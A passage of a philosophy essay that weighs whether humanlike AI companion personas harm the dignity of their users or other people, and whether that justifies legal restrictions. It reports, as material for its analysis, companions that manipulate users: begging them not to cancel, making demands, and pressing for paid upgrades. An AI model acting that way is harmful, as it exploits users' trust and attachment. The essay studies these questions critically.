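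But much of the humiliation in this story comes from Caligula. He would have been forcing the senators to bow, and everyone would have known he was mocking them. If a lonely senator greeted his own horse as "Consul" every morning because it cheered him up, it would be much less clear that his dignity had suffered. Denise is more like the lonely senator, since no one makes her talk to Martin.

### Information, helpdesks, advice and companionship

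The philosophers apply their argument to four uses of chatbots, and it is more convincing for some than for others.

Most of the ChatGPT and Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed said "please" and "thank you" while using the chatbot for tasks. If courtesy conveys recognition of another moral agent, these users offend their own dignity whenever they are polite to a chatbot. But they are probably polite out of habit. One interviewee gave a better reason. He said he behaves well to ChatGPT for his own sake, because he expects that mistreating it would eventually lead him to mistreat real people. That does not seem to show a lack of self-respect.

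Customer service fits the argument best. A woman whose airline has lost her suitcase has a real claim against somebody. She explains, then pleads, and a chatbot apologizes. In Darwall's terms, she is making a demand, but the airline has set things up so that no one receives it. Van der Rijt and colleagues also warn of growing social pressure to deal with chatbots, and that pressure is clearest here, because the woman would much rather talk to a human. She really is in the position of the Roman senators. But the airline put her there, and it seems harsh to call her pleading a failure of self-respect.

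Relying on a chatbot's answers can be servile, depending on whether the user treats them as information or as orders. Asking it for the boiling point of ethanol is no more servile than relying on a thermometer. But a person who asks whether she should forgive her brother, and then feels bound to do as the chatbot recommends, has handed over a decision that is hers to make.

Companionship is the use that matters most for Denise. Friends and lovers make promises, apologise, forgive each other and complain about neglect, all of which presuppose that both sides can answer for what they do. Van der Rijt and colleagues hold that treating a chatbot as a person offends the user's dignity even when the companion does the user good. This is consistent, because a duty of self-respect doesn't depend on whether the user feels better. Similarly, selling a vote is wrong even if the seller spends the money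 well.

Some of the benefits are still awkward for van der Rijt and colleagues' argument. A 50-year-old woman interviewed by Manoli and colleagues credited her Replika with helping her develop self-love and self-respect, which she had long struggled with in her relationship with a human partner. A defender of the argument can answer that feeling worthy is different from respecting one's own standing. The American philosopher Thomas Hill illustrated the difference in "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973) with the Deferential Wife, who serves her husband, gives way to his wishes and is quite happy because she believes that this is her proper place. Her contentment doesn't show that she respects herself. But if the Replika user now has a firmer sense of how her partner ought to treat her, the chatbot has strengthened what van der Rijt and colleagues want to protect.

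Direct replies to their article are still scarce. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren (2026) come nearest in *Is Automated Therapy Dignified?*, which cites the article while discussing therapy by chatbot. They accept that giving a machine to someone who desperately needs a human being may be disrespectful, but they don't think the same is true of a machine that adds to human care. Some people find it demeaning to tell another person about their mental health and can avoid this by telling a chatbot. They also argue that a therapist who fakes concern and mocks clients after hours is worse than software that fakes concern, because the therapist is a moral agent who is actively disrespectful. They do worry about people coming to depend on fake relationships in place of genuine ones, but they probably wouldn't worry much about Denise, who sees her sister every Sunday.

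### Is the user only pretending?

Readers cry over Anna Karenina, and actors kneel to colleagues in cardboard crowns. Nobody thinks these readers and actors have misunderstood their place in the world. If Denise is pretending in the same way when she tells Martin she loves him, she is only acting as if she recognises him as a person.

Some users describe their relationships like this. A divorced 52-year-old man told Manoli and colleagues that he was "married" to his Replika and that the two were expecting a virtual child. He seems to know that this is an elaborate fiction, because he separated it from his real life and said he was "not ready" to believe that she truly had thoughts and emotions.

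However, about half of the 15 Replika users interviewed attributed genuine humanlike qualities to the chatbot. In the survey, 27.7% of Replika users thought that some AI was already sentient, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users. "Bounded personhood", the researchers' term for deep attachment without full belief, therefore describes many devoted users but by no means all.

These two groups present van der Rijt and colleagues with a dilemma. Users who know the persona is a fiction can say they are pretending. Users who sincerely think it is a person may be wrong, but they are trying to show a fellow person due respect, which is hardly servile. The obvious remedy for them is better information.

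The best reply is that much behaviour is neither pretence nor sincere belief. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026), three academics writing on what they call dehumanisation by chatbots, each used the free version of Replika for about two weeks in September 2023 and kept a journal. All three knew how language models work and were looking for problems. Even so, one began to feel sorry for a Replika that kept getting confused and apologising, and eventually bought it some jeans. That researcher didn't believe the software was cold or embarrassed, but wasn't playing a game either.

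A play also ends within a few hours, whereas Denise has been talking to Martin for two years. Pretending for that long can change how a person behaves, and what Denise does is probably better evidence of whether she still controls the fiction than what she says about it. If she tells Martin she'll miss him and then goes to lunch with her sister, she is in control. If she cancels the lunch because Martin would be hurt, she has put a fictional character's feelings ahead of her own plans and her sister's. Van der Rijt and colleagues would have a point about the cancelled lunch, but their argument is difficult to extend to the conversation itself.

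### Pets, the dead and idols

People also talk to dogs and apologise to cats they have trodden on, though neither animal can hold anyone to account. Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher behind much of this tradition, did not think such behaviour was beneath a human being. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he wrote that gratitude to an old horse or dog for its long service is part of a person's duty to himself. That duty calls for treating the animal kindly, but does not require giving it the status of a person.

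A defender of the self-respect argument can reply that a dog has feelings, so kindness to it responds to something real, and that owners don't usually treat their pets as equals. Nor is "pet" how Replika users usually treat their chatbots. When Manoli and colleagues asked them to rank sixteen roles for their chatbots, with 16 for the most fitting, "friend" averaged 13.0, "human" 9.7 and "pet" 5.4.

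The dead are a harder case for the argument. A widow who tells her husband's gravestone about the grandchildren is addressing someone who can't answer, and few people would say that she demeans herself. One can reasonably reply that she is honouring the standing he once had as a person, but that means giving up the idea that recognition must be reciprocal at the time. The recipient then only has to be, or have been, someone who deserves recognition. A chatbot that imitates the dead husband falls between the gravestone and an ordinary chatbot, because the widow may be addressing him through it or may have begun to treat the imitation as him. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (2026) lists such "deadbots" among the uses that critics regard as a threat to self-respect.

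Philosophers can also question whether a Kantian should start from reciprocity. Mosti's conference paper *'From Now On, I Choose How to Act'*, which names van der Rijt and colleagues among the accounts it departs from, starts from the user's awareness of herself as someone who decides how to act. On this view, she can have a morally significant relationship with a chatbot because the chatbot shapes what she sees reason to do, even though it is not a moral agent and gives nothing back. Mosti then asks which forms of that relationship are better than others, which would be hard to ask if one condemned every one-sided relationship.

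Kant gives van der Rijt and colleagues some support. He condemned kneeling to show reverence for heavenly things, and thought it just as undignified to call on them in images, because the worshipper then humbles himself before an idol he has made. Someone who customises a companion's face, name and personality and then begs it for forgiveness comes close to this. Whether the comparison strengthens the argument depends on whether one thinks kneeling in church is undignified, and many readers will be more confident that these worshippers keep their dignity than that Kant was right.

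### Affection without obedience

People can love something without giving it authority over them. Many are devoted to childhood bears, old cars or football clubs, and a man who is fond of his car doesn't think it has a right to make demands of him. Darwall's theory is about authority, so affection alone should not offend the user's dignity.

Many users know they have a great deal of power over their companions. One person interviewed by Manoli and colleagues wanted to keep the "right to turn Replika off" and liked being able to change the subject without the chatbot taking it personally. The researchers note that users can erase memories, regenerate replies they dislike and shut the system down. Servants have no such control over their masters, and if anything, an observer might worry that these users are too used to getting their own way.

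The same 50-year-old woman who credited her Replika with improving her self-respect once asked it whether it shouldn't advise her to delete the app if it loved her unconditionally. The chatbot replied that it wanted a week or two of holiday. She was heartbroken and pleaded for forgiveness, but then she erased the conversation from its memory, exercising a power that nobody has over a human partner.

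Earlier evidence suggests that some users do give in to a chatbot's demands. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 posts written between 2017 and 2021 on a Reddit forum for Replika users. Some users felt that the chatbot had its own needs and emotions, which they had to attend to. Psychologists call this "role-taking", and it also occurs in unhealthy relationships between humans. The researchers selected posts that mentioned mental health, so the study can't show how common the pattern is, and Replika then ran on much older technology. The study does show that affection can turn into something like obedience, at least when the persona keeps making demands.

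If conceding authority is what offends dignity, policy should focus on the demands a persona makes of the user, such as "you have to stay" or "you owe me an answer". "I love you" makes no such demand, so a ban on professed feelings, the restriction that worries Denise, would remove many harmless sentences. It might also miss a persona that orders its user about without professing any feelings.

Monti and colleagues avoid this objection with an argument that doesn't depend on authority. They start from the ethics of care, a branch of moral philosophy in which human worth depends on relationships between people who are vulnerable and need each other. Replika promises such a relationship but can't provide it, because software has no needs of its own. The user offers real trust and care and receives an imitation, along with nudges to pay for an upgrade. In their view, this indirectly harms her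 dignity by treating her as less than human when she is being most personal.

This describes one disappointing aspect of Replika well, but the criticism may be too broad. A diary isn't vulnerable either, and people have confided in diaries for centuries without anyone calling it dehumanising. Two of the Replika users interviewed by Manoli and colleagues used the chatbot as a diary. Monti and colleagues would probably answer that no diary claims to care. That is true, but it means the problem is the false promise, and the harm is less obvious for a user like Denise, who never believed it. Two weeks of journals by three sceptical academics can't settle whether such users are harmed, and Monti and colleagues accept that some users may gain confidence and self-knowledge.

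### What if the AI has moral status?

The whole argument depends on the claim that chatbots lack the necessary rational and moral capacities. Van der Rijt and colleagues limit this claim to "current chatbots", and they published the preprint in February 2025, so they had the systems of 2024 in mind. The claim about rational capacities is much weaker now, since newer models can carry out long pieces of reasoning. The claim about moral capacities is harder to test. A chatbot can apologise, admit that a complaint is fair and change its behaviour for the rest of the conversation. People still disagree about whether it is then holding itself to account or only producing the sentences of someone who does.

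Disputes about AI's moral status often focus on whether a system can suffer. That matters less here, because Darwall's account depends on the ability to make and answer claims. If Martin could suffer but couldn't answer for anything, he would be in roughly the position of a dog. Denise would have good reason to be kind to him, and her kindness would no longer be empty, but it would still be wrong for her to treat him as someone entitled to give her orders. If Martin could truly answer for what he did, the argument would fail, because Denise would owe him recognition and might fail in her duty by refusing it.

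Other philosophers focus on how people relate to a machine rather than on the machine's own properties. An article from the Prindle Institute (2025) describes one such view, that of Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology. One of his examples is an elderly person who is very attached to a Paro, a robotic seal, and regards it as a pet. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* defines dignity as the respect that an entity can claim because a community collectively treats it as a person. A society could in principle extend that status to AI systems, but Denise can't do so alone.

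Users who aren't sure whether a chatbot matters morally have another defence. Someone who is courteous to it just in case is acting on her own moral judgement, which is hard to call servile even if the judgement is wrong. A 40-year-old interviewee backed up her chats every month because she felt she had obligations as the partner with a body. Critics may find this excessive, but she asked herself what she owed and acted on the answer, which is roughly how Kant thought a moral agent should behave.

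### From a duty to oneself to a law

Even if van der Rijt and colleagues are right and Denise wrongs herself a little every morning, a government still needs a reason to intervene, and the tradition behind their argument offers few such reasons.

Kant divided duties into duties of right, which a state may enforce, and duties of virtue, which it may not. Paying a debt is a duty of right, while his warnings against servility and kneeling concern duties of virtue. He thought that other people can force someone to act in a certain way but can't force her to adopt an aim. Officials could delete Martin, but this would not make Denise respect herself, and it might suggest to her that her judgement about her private life counts for little.

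Philosophers have also long debated whether a person can owe a duty to herself. If Tom owes Ann ten pounds, Ann can cancel the debt. It seems that Denise could likewise cancel a duty to respect herself, and a duty she can cancel whenever she likes is hardly a duty. Kant answered, in effect, that the claim to respect belongs to the humanity in each person, and that no individual can waive it. This resembles the objective dignity on which French and German judges relied, but a court that banned Martin for Denise's sake alone would be going further than any of them did.

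Hill's account is even less suited to legislation, because it is about an attitude. His Deferential Wife is servile because she doesn't understand her own rights or doesn't value them properly. Another woman might cook the same dinners and give way in the same arguments while knowing she is entitled to refuse, and Hill would not call her servile. Someone who saw only their behavior could not tell the two women apart. Chat logs would be little better evidence, since a user who writes "please don't leave me" may be desperate, joking or role-playing. Hill set out to explain what servile people get wrong, and he did not propose to ban deferential behavior.

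Most duties to oneself have never become laws. *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use* examines the work of Timothy Aylsworth and Clinton Castro, who have argued that having ChatGPT write one's humanities essays breaches a duty to cultivate one's own humanity. A university may well forbid this, but few people would want a law against doing it for fun outside a university.

Kaczmarek, in *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked*, doubts that even private criticism is always appropriate. She thinks that people have a duty to avoid deceiving themselves, though other considerations can outweigh it, and that a man who lets himself be charmed by a chatbot's declarations may breach that duty. He can reasonably tell himself that he shouldn't settle for a simulation, but that doesn't entitle anyone else to tell him so when the chatbot makes him happy and less lonely. If even a friend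 may lack the standing to criticize him, a government needs a very good reason to stop him.

Kant does offer one possible connection to the law, a duty he called rightful honour and placed among the duties of right. It forbids people to make themselves a mere means for others, and modern Kantians use it to explain why nobody can validly sell himself into slavery. The duty applies between persons, and the self-respect argument assumes Martin isn't a person, so it can't govern how Denise treats him. It could apply to her dealings with the company, however. A Kantian might use it to oppose a contract or design that lets the company exploit her, such as one that has Martin beg whenever she tries to cancel.

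Monti and colleagues come closer to this approach when they call for AI regulation to refer to dignity more directly. They see the user as someone whom a service harms, not as someone who fails in a duty, and harm is much more familiar in law. But a legislator who relies on harm has to show that the company is harming Denise, whereas van der Rijt and colleagues can say that the offence to dignity stands even if she is thriving.

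## Do humanlike personas harm the dignity of people other than the user?

If Martin harms someone other than Denise, such as her sister, a colleague or a stranger, a law that protects that person isn't paternalistic toward Denise in Dworkin's sense. Her consent can't settle the matter either, because the person harmed hasn't consented. Even Mill, who thought a person's own good was not a sufficient reason to coerce him, allowed coercion to prevent harm to others.

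Anyone who argues that humanlike personas harm the dignity of people other than the user has to say who is harmed and how. Those harmed could be the people the user deals with after the chat, human beings in general, or the specific people some personas copy.

### Practising on a partner who never objects

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes users' power to switch off, rewind or edit a companion as a form of subordination that humans would rarely tolerate. Companions also sometimes put up with abuse without setting any boundary. *AI Will Always Love You* (2025), a study of bias in romantic personas, quotes a Replika user who berated an AI girlfriend whenever "she would try and speak up" and said it went on for hours. It also quotes an expert who fears that people will make a habit of demeaning a virtual girlfriend and carry it into their relationships with humans.

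One worry is that using a persona could change how someone treats other people. Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong partly because it dulls the compassion people need for each other, and German judges feared something similar about laser games. The argument about personas is that respecting someone's dignity means accepting that they have a say. A man who spends his evenings with a persona partner that has no say, and never sulks or leaves, may get used to that and treat his next human girlfriend worse.

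But people often keep contexts apart. A driver who shouts at his satnav doesn't usually shout at his passengers. The user who berated his Replika may also have been cruel already, in which case the app didn't change his character. We need evidence to tell whether the habit of abusing a persona carries over to how users treat other people.

Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, give a psychological reason to expect humanlike personas to harm the dignity of people other than the user. They argue that when users see an AI as conscious, talking to it activates the same mental schemas as talking to a person, so how they treat the AI can shape how they treat people. They suggest that society might regulate how people treat AI, or how companies build it, without assuming that the AI is sentient.

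Experimenters have found some carry-over, though not quite the kind that the domination argument predicts. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,261 people each had two and a half minutes to write a funny photo caption with a partner. The partner was always the language model GPT-4, but some participants believed it was a person called Alex. Everyone then rated a caption that supposedly came from another participant. People who thought they had worked with an AI gave ratings that were lower by about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. They had also been more demanding towards their partner, though no less polite. The researchers collected the ratings straight after the chat and did not test how long the effect lasts.

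*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two larger experiments with 4,171 American adults. Participants played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by cheating the other. Some believed their partner was a bot and others believed it was a human, but a simple program made the moves in both cases. They then played ten rounds with a real person. In the first experiment, the odds of cooperating with this new person were about half as high after a "bot" as after a "human". Suspicion may explain some of this gap, because people who thought they had just played with a bot were more likely to doubt that the next partner was real. In the second experiment, the researchers changed how they paired people and the difference in suspicion disappeared,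 but the odds of cooperating were still about a quarter lower after a "bot".

The program's behaviour mattered too. Participants whose first partner always cooperated treated the next person better than those whose first partner had moved at random, at least for the first few rounds. This is awkward for the domination argument, because if an endlessly obliging partner spoils people, these participants should have treated the next person worse. Participants did exploit obliging bots more readily than obliging humans, but only the partners that always cheated made people less cooperative later on.

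In both sets of experiments, people became colder because they believed they were dealing with a machine. Harrell and Traeger found that lower empathy for the bot partly explained the effect. A less humanlike chatbot might therefore be worse for third parties, because users would feel less for it. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) found that a humanlike identity and expressions of emotion increased people's empathy for a chatbot and made them more helpful towards it, which supports this suspicion. Banning chatbots from professing feelings could remove one of the things that keep users in the habit of being considerate.

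Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their experiments, people who saw robots or virtual assistants as emotionally skilled attributed more of a mind to the machines and less humanity to other people, and were more willing to support inconsiderate treatment of employees. The proposed mechanism is assimilation. Just as thinking about a politician caught in a scandal lowers people's trust in politicians generally, thinking about a machine that seems to have a partial mind may lower their estimate of minds in general. The effect weakened when the machine was only good at reasoning, or when its abilities were plainly unlike a human's. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025), a summary of the research, advises companies to stress how AI differs from humans and to remind customers when they are dealing with a real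 person.

It is hard to write one law that addresses both findings, because removing a persona's expressions of feeling may lead users to practise coldness, while keeping them may lead users to think less of people. Both effects could be real, since the first concerns how users behave towards a machine and the second concerns what they believe about it.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is the experiment that most resembles Denise's mornings. People either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games every day for 21 days. The researchers found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. Over the first two weeks, the chatbot users reported a growing desire to connect with other people. Those who anthropomorphised the chatbot more also reported more impact on their relationships,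 but anthropomorphism wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the impact, and the impact may have been positive.

The domination argument is about people who insult, rewind or edit an AI romantic partner for months, and none of these experiments had anyone do that. The argument is still plausible, but nobody has tested it properly.

If someone did confirm it, the natural response would be a rule about abuse. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that a companion could impose a time-out after abusive messages and stay cool until the user makes some effort to repair the relationship. This would make the persona more humanlike, and it would not affect Denise, who is polite to Martin. A government acting on the existing evidence would have to start with office assistants instead, because the people in Tey and colleagues' experiments were writing captions with a chatbot, not confiding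 in it.

### Counterfeit people

In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted at length by the philosophy news site Daily Nous in *Dennett on AI*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett compared AI systems that can pass for human to forged money. Forged money harms even people who never touch a forged note, because everyone has to check their change. Dennett called these systems "counterfeit people", considered them the most dangerous artifacts in history, and wanted to outlaw both making them and passing them along. He feared that they would destroy trust between people, and that whoever controlled them could steer citizens' attention until democratic consent meant little.

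The point about trust can be put in terms of dignity. Suppose Denise's sister phones her bank, and the clerk won't listen until she proves she is human. She has lost some of the standing that people normally grant each other without thinking, even though she has never used a companion app.

Martin doesn't contribute to this problem, though, because Denise knows he is an AI. In the same way, toy money marked "toy" doesn't threaten the currency. Some of Dennett's own remedies fit this reply. Wadler (2023), in *The problem with counterfeit people*, quotes Dennett agreeing with the historian Yuval Noah Harari that AI should have to disclose that it is AI, and proposing a watermark like the one that protects banknotes. A persona could carry such a mark and still have humanlike details such as a Norfolk accent and a pig farm.

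*Chatbots Are Not People*, from the American consumer group Public Citizen, borrows Dennett's phrase but argues that labels are not enough, because even a clearly labelled system can trick users into believing that there is a sentient mind behind it. It lists features that companies could remove, including first-person pronouns, personal anecdotes and the "um" before an answer. The argument may be right, but it concerns harm to users rather than to other people. If a user half believes that Martin has a mind, her belief doesn't make it harder for her sister to prove herself human.

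Dennett had argued for decades that it makes sense to treat a system as having beliefs and desires whenever this helps to predict what it will do. Some readers of Daily Nous thought this left him in no position to complain about counterfeit people, and one wondered what he could say to someone who finds it useful to treat them as real. Another replied that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. That reply seems right, and it also lets Denise say that Martin "wants" to hear about her shift without implying that he is a person.

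### Does humanising machines lower people?

Besides deception, Monti and colleagues worry about a "double bind" in which people attribute thought and emotion to machines while denying them to humans. They expect chatbots to shape what a large audience understands by friendship and love. People may lower their expectations to match what is easily available, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum calls "adaptive preferences", and may then bring those lower expectations to their relationships with each other. Monti and colleagues also describe a more literal kind of dehumanisation, in which institutions replace human carers with software because it is cheaper. That could certainly harm patients, but it is a complaint about institutions, and taking Martin away from Denise would not make a hospital rehire its nurses.

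Their evidence that users pass dehumanisation on to others is correlational. Shin and Kim reported in 2020 that people who anthropomorphise machines more also tend to dehumanise people more. *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports the same pattern in four studies, and also links anthropomorphising machines to greater support for dehumanising policies. But loneliness could produce both tendencies, since lonely people see more humanity in machines and may also feel more distant from other people. Kim and McGill offer better evidence because they varied how emotionally capable the machines seemed.

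On the other side, Santoro and Monin's *The AI Effect* (2023) found that people who had learned about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. People apparently respond to clever machines partly by caring more about what the machines lack. But rating an attribute as essential doesn't show that people treat each other more kindly.

The Catholic Church has argued most insistently that humanlike personas harm the dignity of human beings in general. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) calls AI "a tool, not a person" and criticises language that blurs the difference. It holds that people should never misrepresent AI as a person and that doing so for fraud could erode social trust, which is close to Dennett's view. It also warns that children used to chatbots may treat human relationships as transactions and see their teachers as mere dispensers of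 information. It is more measured about companionship. It welcomes AI that helps people connect with each other, but says that those who replace God and other people with technology risk ending up with "a lifeless image".

Pope Leo XIV (2026) has since gone further in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, which calls faces and voices sacred and warns that people who substitute chatbots for human relationships surround themselves with "a world of mirrors". He says they miss encountering people who are different from them, which harms society as well as the individual. He adds that appropriate regulation can protect people from becoming emotionally attached to chatbots. In May, *Audience with participants in the International Conference “Preserving Human Voices and Faces”* (Leo XIV, 2026) connected chatbots that exploit the need for relationships with "an eclipse of the sense of what it means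 to be human". The remedy he discussed there was education, including about God.

A secular state can't ban something for obscuring the image of God, but much of this argument doesn't depend on theology. A society needs its members to put up with people who are unlike them, and an agreeable persona lets them avoid doing so. But no particular person has a right to Denise's company. A woman who enters a silent convent also withdraws from her friends and suitors, and the Church does not think she wrongs them.

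If millions of people withdrew at once, everyone else might be worse off, and a government could reasonably try to prevent that. But it would first have to show that companions cause people to withdraw, and the 21-day experiment found no such overall effect. As Leo XIV words it, his suggestion about emotional attachments is meant to protect the individuals who form them, so it is again paternalistic.

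Someone could still argue that imitating persons is an affront to humanity regardless of its effects. This is the objective dignity argument again, with humanity rather than Denise as the injured party. The laser-game ban shows that a court may accept it. But a government that relies on this argument is defending a value, and it can't also claim to be protecting Denise's sister.

### The people whom personas copy

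In November 2025, a Chinese woman surnamed Chen made a persona of her ex-boyfriend on ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. She described his background and personality and uploaded recordings of his voice. According to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, she and the persona had exchanged more than 35,000 messages by the time ByteDance shut down the feature. "I saw it as him and me in a parallel universe," she said.

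Chen's consent to these conversations doesn't cover the man whose voice the software uses. Both ideas of dignity support his claim. If dignity is autonomy, he decides whether to be on intimate terms with Chen. If it is objective, there is something degrading about turning a particular man into adjustable material, which is roughly what Dürig's object formula condemns. The domination argument is also much stronger here, because a user who berates a copy of her ex is humiliating the likeness of a real person. The Vatican similarly says that deepfakes can leave "real wounds" in the dignity of the people they depict, even though the images are artificial.

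A defender of Chen could answer that people have always done this in their heads, rehearsing arguments with former partners, rereading old letters and putting exes into novels. If Chen's ex never finds out, it is hard to say what he has lost. But secretly reading someone's diary wrongs them even if they never learn of it, and Chen did more than imagine him. Chen gave recordings of him to a company whose software could then produce any number of new sentences in his voice. A sensible rule would cover the recordings and any recognisable likeness, but not an invented boyfriend who merely shares his taste in films.

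Celebrities can license their likeness, and some people will gladly do so but may later regret it. The philosophers Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel worked on DigiDan, a language model trained on Dennett's writing with his permission. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* suggests that Dennett's experience with DigiDan may have contributed to his alarm about counterfeit people. Nobody knows whether it did, but the possibility is a good reason to let people withdraw their consent.

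A persona can imitate a dead person, who can't be asked for permission. Monti and colleagues recount that Replika began when its co-founder, Eugenia Kuyda, built a chatbot from a dead friend's text messages. Most people care while they are alive about what will happen to their bodies, letters and names, though some philosophers doubt that anything can harm a person who no longer exists. The law already respects wills, and people could similarly record whether a company may imitate them. If someone left no instructions, her relatives may disagree. A widow might find comfort in her husband's voice while their son can't bear to hear it say things his father never said. The son's objection should be considered because he is not a user and has agreed to nothing.

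None of this applies to invented characters, because they don't copy a real person. Philosophical Disquisitions treats simulations of real people as one example of the broader class that Dennett attacked, but when the user knows that she is talking to software, only these simulations have an identifiable victim. Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen did not distinguish between real and invented people when China's new rules took effect in July 2026. Chen lost a persona of her ex-boyfriend, a postgraduate surnamed Li lost Scaramouche, a video game character, and a user surnamed Tang lost the original characters with whom she developed stories. The rules were aimed at emotional dependence, so the platforms had no particular reason to sort personas by origin. A rule about likeness would have covered Chen's persona but not Tang's. The games company that owns Scaramouche may have a copyright complaint, but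 that complaint would not concern a person's dignity.

Such a rule would not affect Martin unless his voice was cloned from a real Norfolk farmer's. The farmer could then demand that the company stop using the voice, and Denise would have to get used to a new one.

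## Is dignity too vague or too paternalistic to justify a restriction?

A legislator can protect the man whose voice Chen uploaded without settling what dignity means in general, because he has a complaint of his own. Martin copies nobody, so a law that stops him from telling Denise he loves her has to rely much more on dignity. Some critics say that the word is empty and adds nothing to more precise ideas such as autonomy and harm. Others say that a government that invokes dignity against a willing adult is simply being paternalistic.

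The vagueness and paternalism objections are independent of each other. If "dignity" has no definite meaning, it can't support a ban, even in a country that accepts overruling people for their own good. And even a perfect definition of dignity wouldn't show that officials may enforce it against Denise.

### The charge that dignity is empty

In her 2003 editorial *Dignity is a useless concept*, the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that appeals to dignity in medical ethics are either vague restatements of more precise notions or slogans that add nothing. She thought dignity means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. If Macklin is right, it is hard to defend a persona ban by citing Denise's dignity, because respect for her autonomy is a reason not to interfere with her choice.

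The legal scholars Mirko Bagaric and James Allan called dignity "vacuous" in 2006. They wanted lawyers to stop basing rights on it until someone could say where it comes from and what it means. Coghlan, who defends dignity in *The Moral Depth of Human Dignity*, lists them among sceptics of the idea, along with the philosopher Peter Singer, who thinks people use this fine-sounding word when they have no arguments.

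The psychologist Steven Pinker was angrier in *The Stupidity of Dignity*, a New Republic essay attacking a volume on dignity from President George W. Bush's bioethics council. UK Human Rights Blog's *The march of “dignity”* (2012) quotes his three complaints. The first is that dignity is relative, because what counts as dignified varies with the time, the place and the observer. The second is that it is fungible, because people trade it for other goods, as they do when they agree to a colonoscopy. The third is that it is often harmful, because people have rioted and killed to protect the dignity of religious figures.

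Most of these examples concern looking dignified. A patient on an examination table has lost some composure but none of her worth as a person. Public Discourse answers Pinker with the ethicist Daniel Sulmasy's distinction between the worth every human being has, the flourishing that slavery destroys, and the credit people earn by their conduct. This distinction answers much of Pinker's criticism, but it doesn't help justify restricting Martin. Some people will find it embarrassing that a 54-year-old says "good morning, darling" to an app, but their embarrassment is about how she looks and isn't evidence that anyone has violated her worth.

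Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, make similar complaints about debates over AI. They note that the EU's AI Act uses the word "dignity" six times without explicitly defining it. Writers have used dignity to argue both for and against care robots for old people. Some think sex robots would recognise the dignity of disabled people's sexual lives, while others think the robots would infringe women's dignity.

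Opposite conclusions don't prove that a word is meaningless, though, and Rueda and colleagues concede that other ethical principles may have the same problem. Two nurses might agree that dignity includes not feeling ashamed while being washed, but disagree about whether a patient would feel less ashamed with a robot or a stranger. They can settle that by asking patients. The dispute about sex robots is different because it involves two groups of people, and both sides could be right, so anyone who appeals to dignity at least has to specify whose dignity they mean.

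Rueda and colleagues also ask how a chatbot could threaten dignity if dignity is a worth that nobody can lose. They suggest reading the claim that a technology violates dignity more charitably, to mean that someone has treated a person as though she had none. A critic of companions then has to say who treats Denise like that, and Van der Rijt and colleagues answer, in effect, that she does it herself.

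### Taking the word out

Macklin's claim suggests testing any complaint about personas by replacing the word "dignity" with a plainer objection and seeing whether anything is missing. Rueda and colleagues recommend something similar because they think "dignity" often stands in for more concrete concerns such as equality, autonomy or undue harm.

| Complaint about dignity | The same complaint in plainer words | What is left over |
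|---|---|---|
| A persona lets its user believe that it is human | Deception | Nothing obvious |
| A persona weeps and begs when its user tries to cancel | Manipulation | Nothing obvious |
| A user drops her friends for a companion | Harm, if the companion caused it | Nothing obvious |
| A care home gives poor residents a chatbot and rich residents a nurse | Inequality | Perhaps the message that poor residents matter less |
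| A persona speaks in a former partner's voice | He has lost control of his voice | Perhaps the insult of becoming adjustable material |
| A user shows a chatbot the respect due to a person | No good equivalent | A failure of self-respect |
| A machine that imitates love is an affront to humanity | No good equivalent | The whole complaint |

Plain words make a complaint easier to check. An investigator can find out whether an app deceives people, and if it deceives some users but not Denise, the complaint doesn't apply to her. Someone who says only that the app "offends human dignity" never has to check whether the complaint applies to her.

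Macklin's substitute for dignity, respect for persons or their autonomy, seems too narrow for the care home. In a reply to Macklin reported by BioEdge, the philosopher Linda Barclay points out that hospitals often treat patients as social inferiors. A doctor can explain the options, obtain consent and still speak to a homeless man as if he were a nuisance. Personas could do this too. Suppose Denise's card expires, and the company has Martin tell her that he doesn't waste his time on women who can't pay. The company has recognisably wronged her by treating her with contempt, even though Martin isn't deceiving her or trying to keep her, and she remains free to do as she likes. It is reasonable to call this an attack on her dignity, although "insult" would describe it nearly as well.

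The last two complaints in the table still hold after the test, and a regulator would need them to ban affectionate personas for users like Denise. Dignity therefore does add something here, but it has to justify the ban alone, without relying on any of the wrongs that lawyers already know how to prove.

There are also objections to the test itself. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* points out that if respecting people's worth were the same as respecting their autonomy, voluntary slavery would not in itself infringe human dignity, a conclusion only some libertarians would accept. It adds that replacing a word with other words works just as well against rights, which Bentham and Marx wanted to do without.

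Both points are fair, but slavery isn't much like an app that Denise can delete whenever she wants. Legislators also usually don't need to explain as fully as philosophers do why something is wrong. Lying may be wrong because it offends the dignity of the person deceived, but a parliament can outlaw fraud without deciding whether that is the reason.

### Mill and Feinberg on private choices

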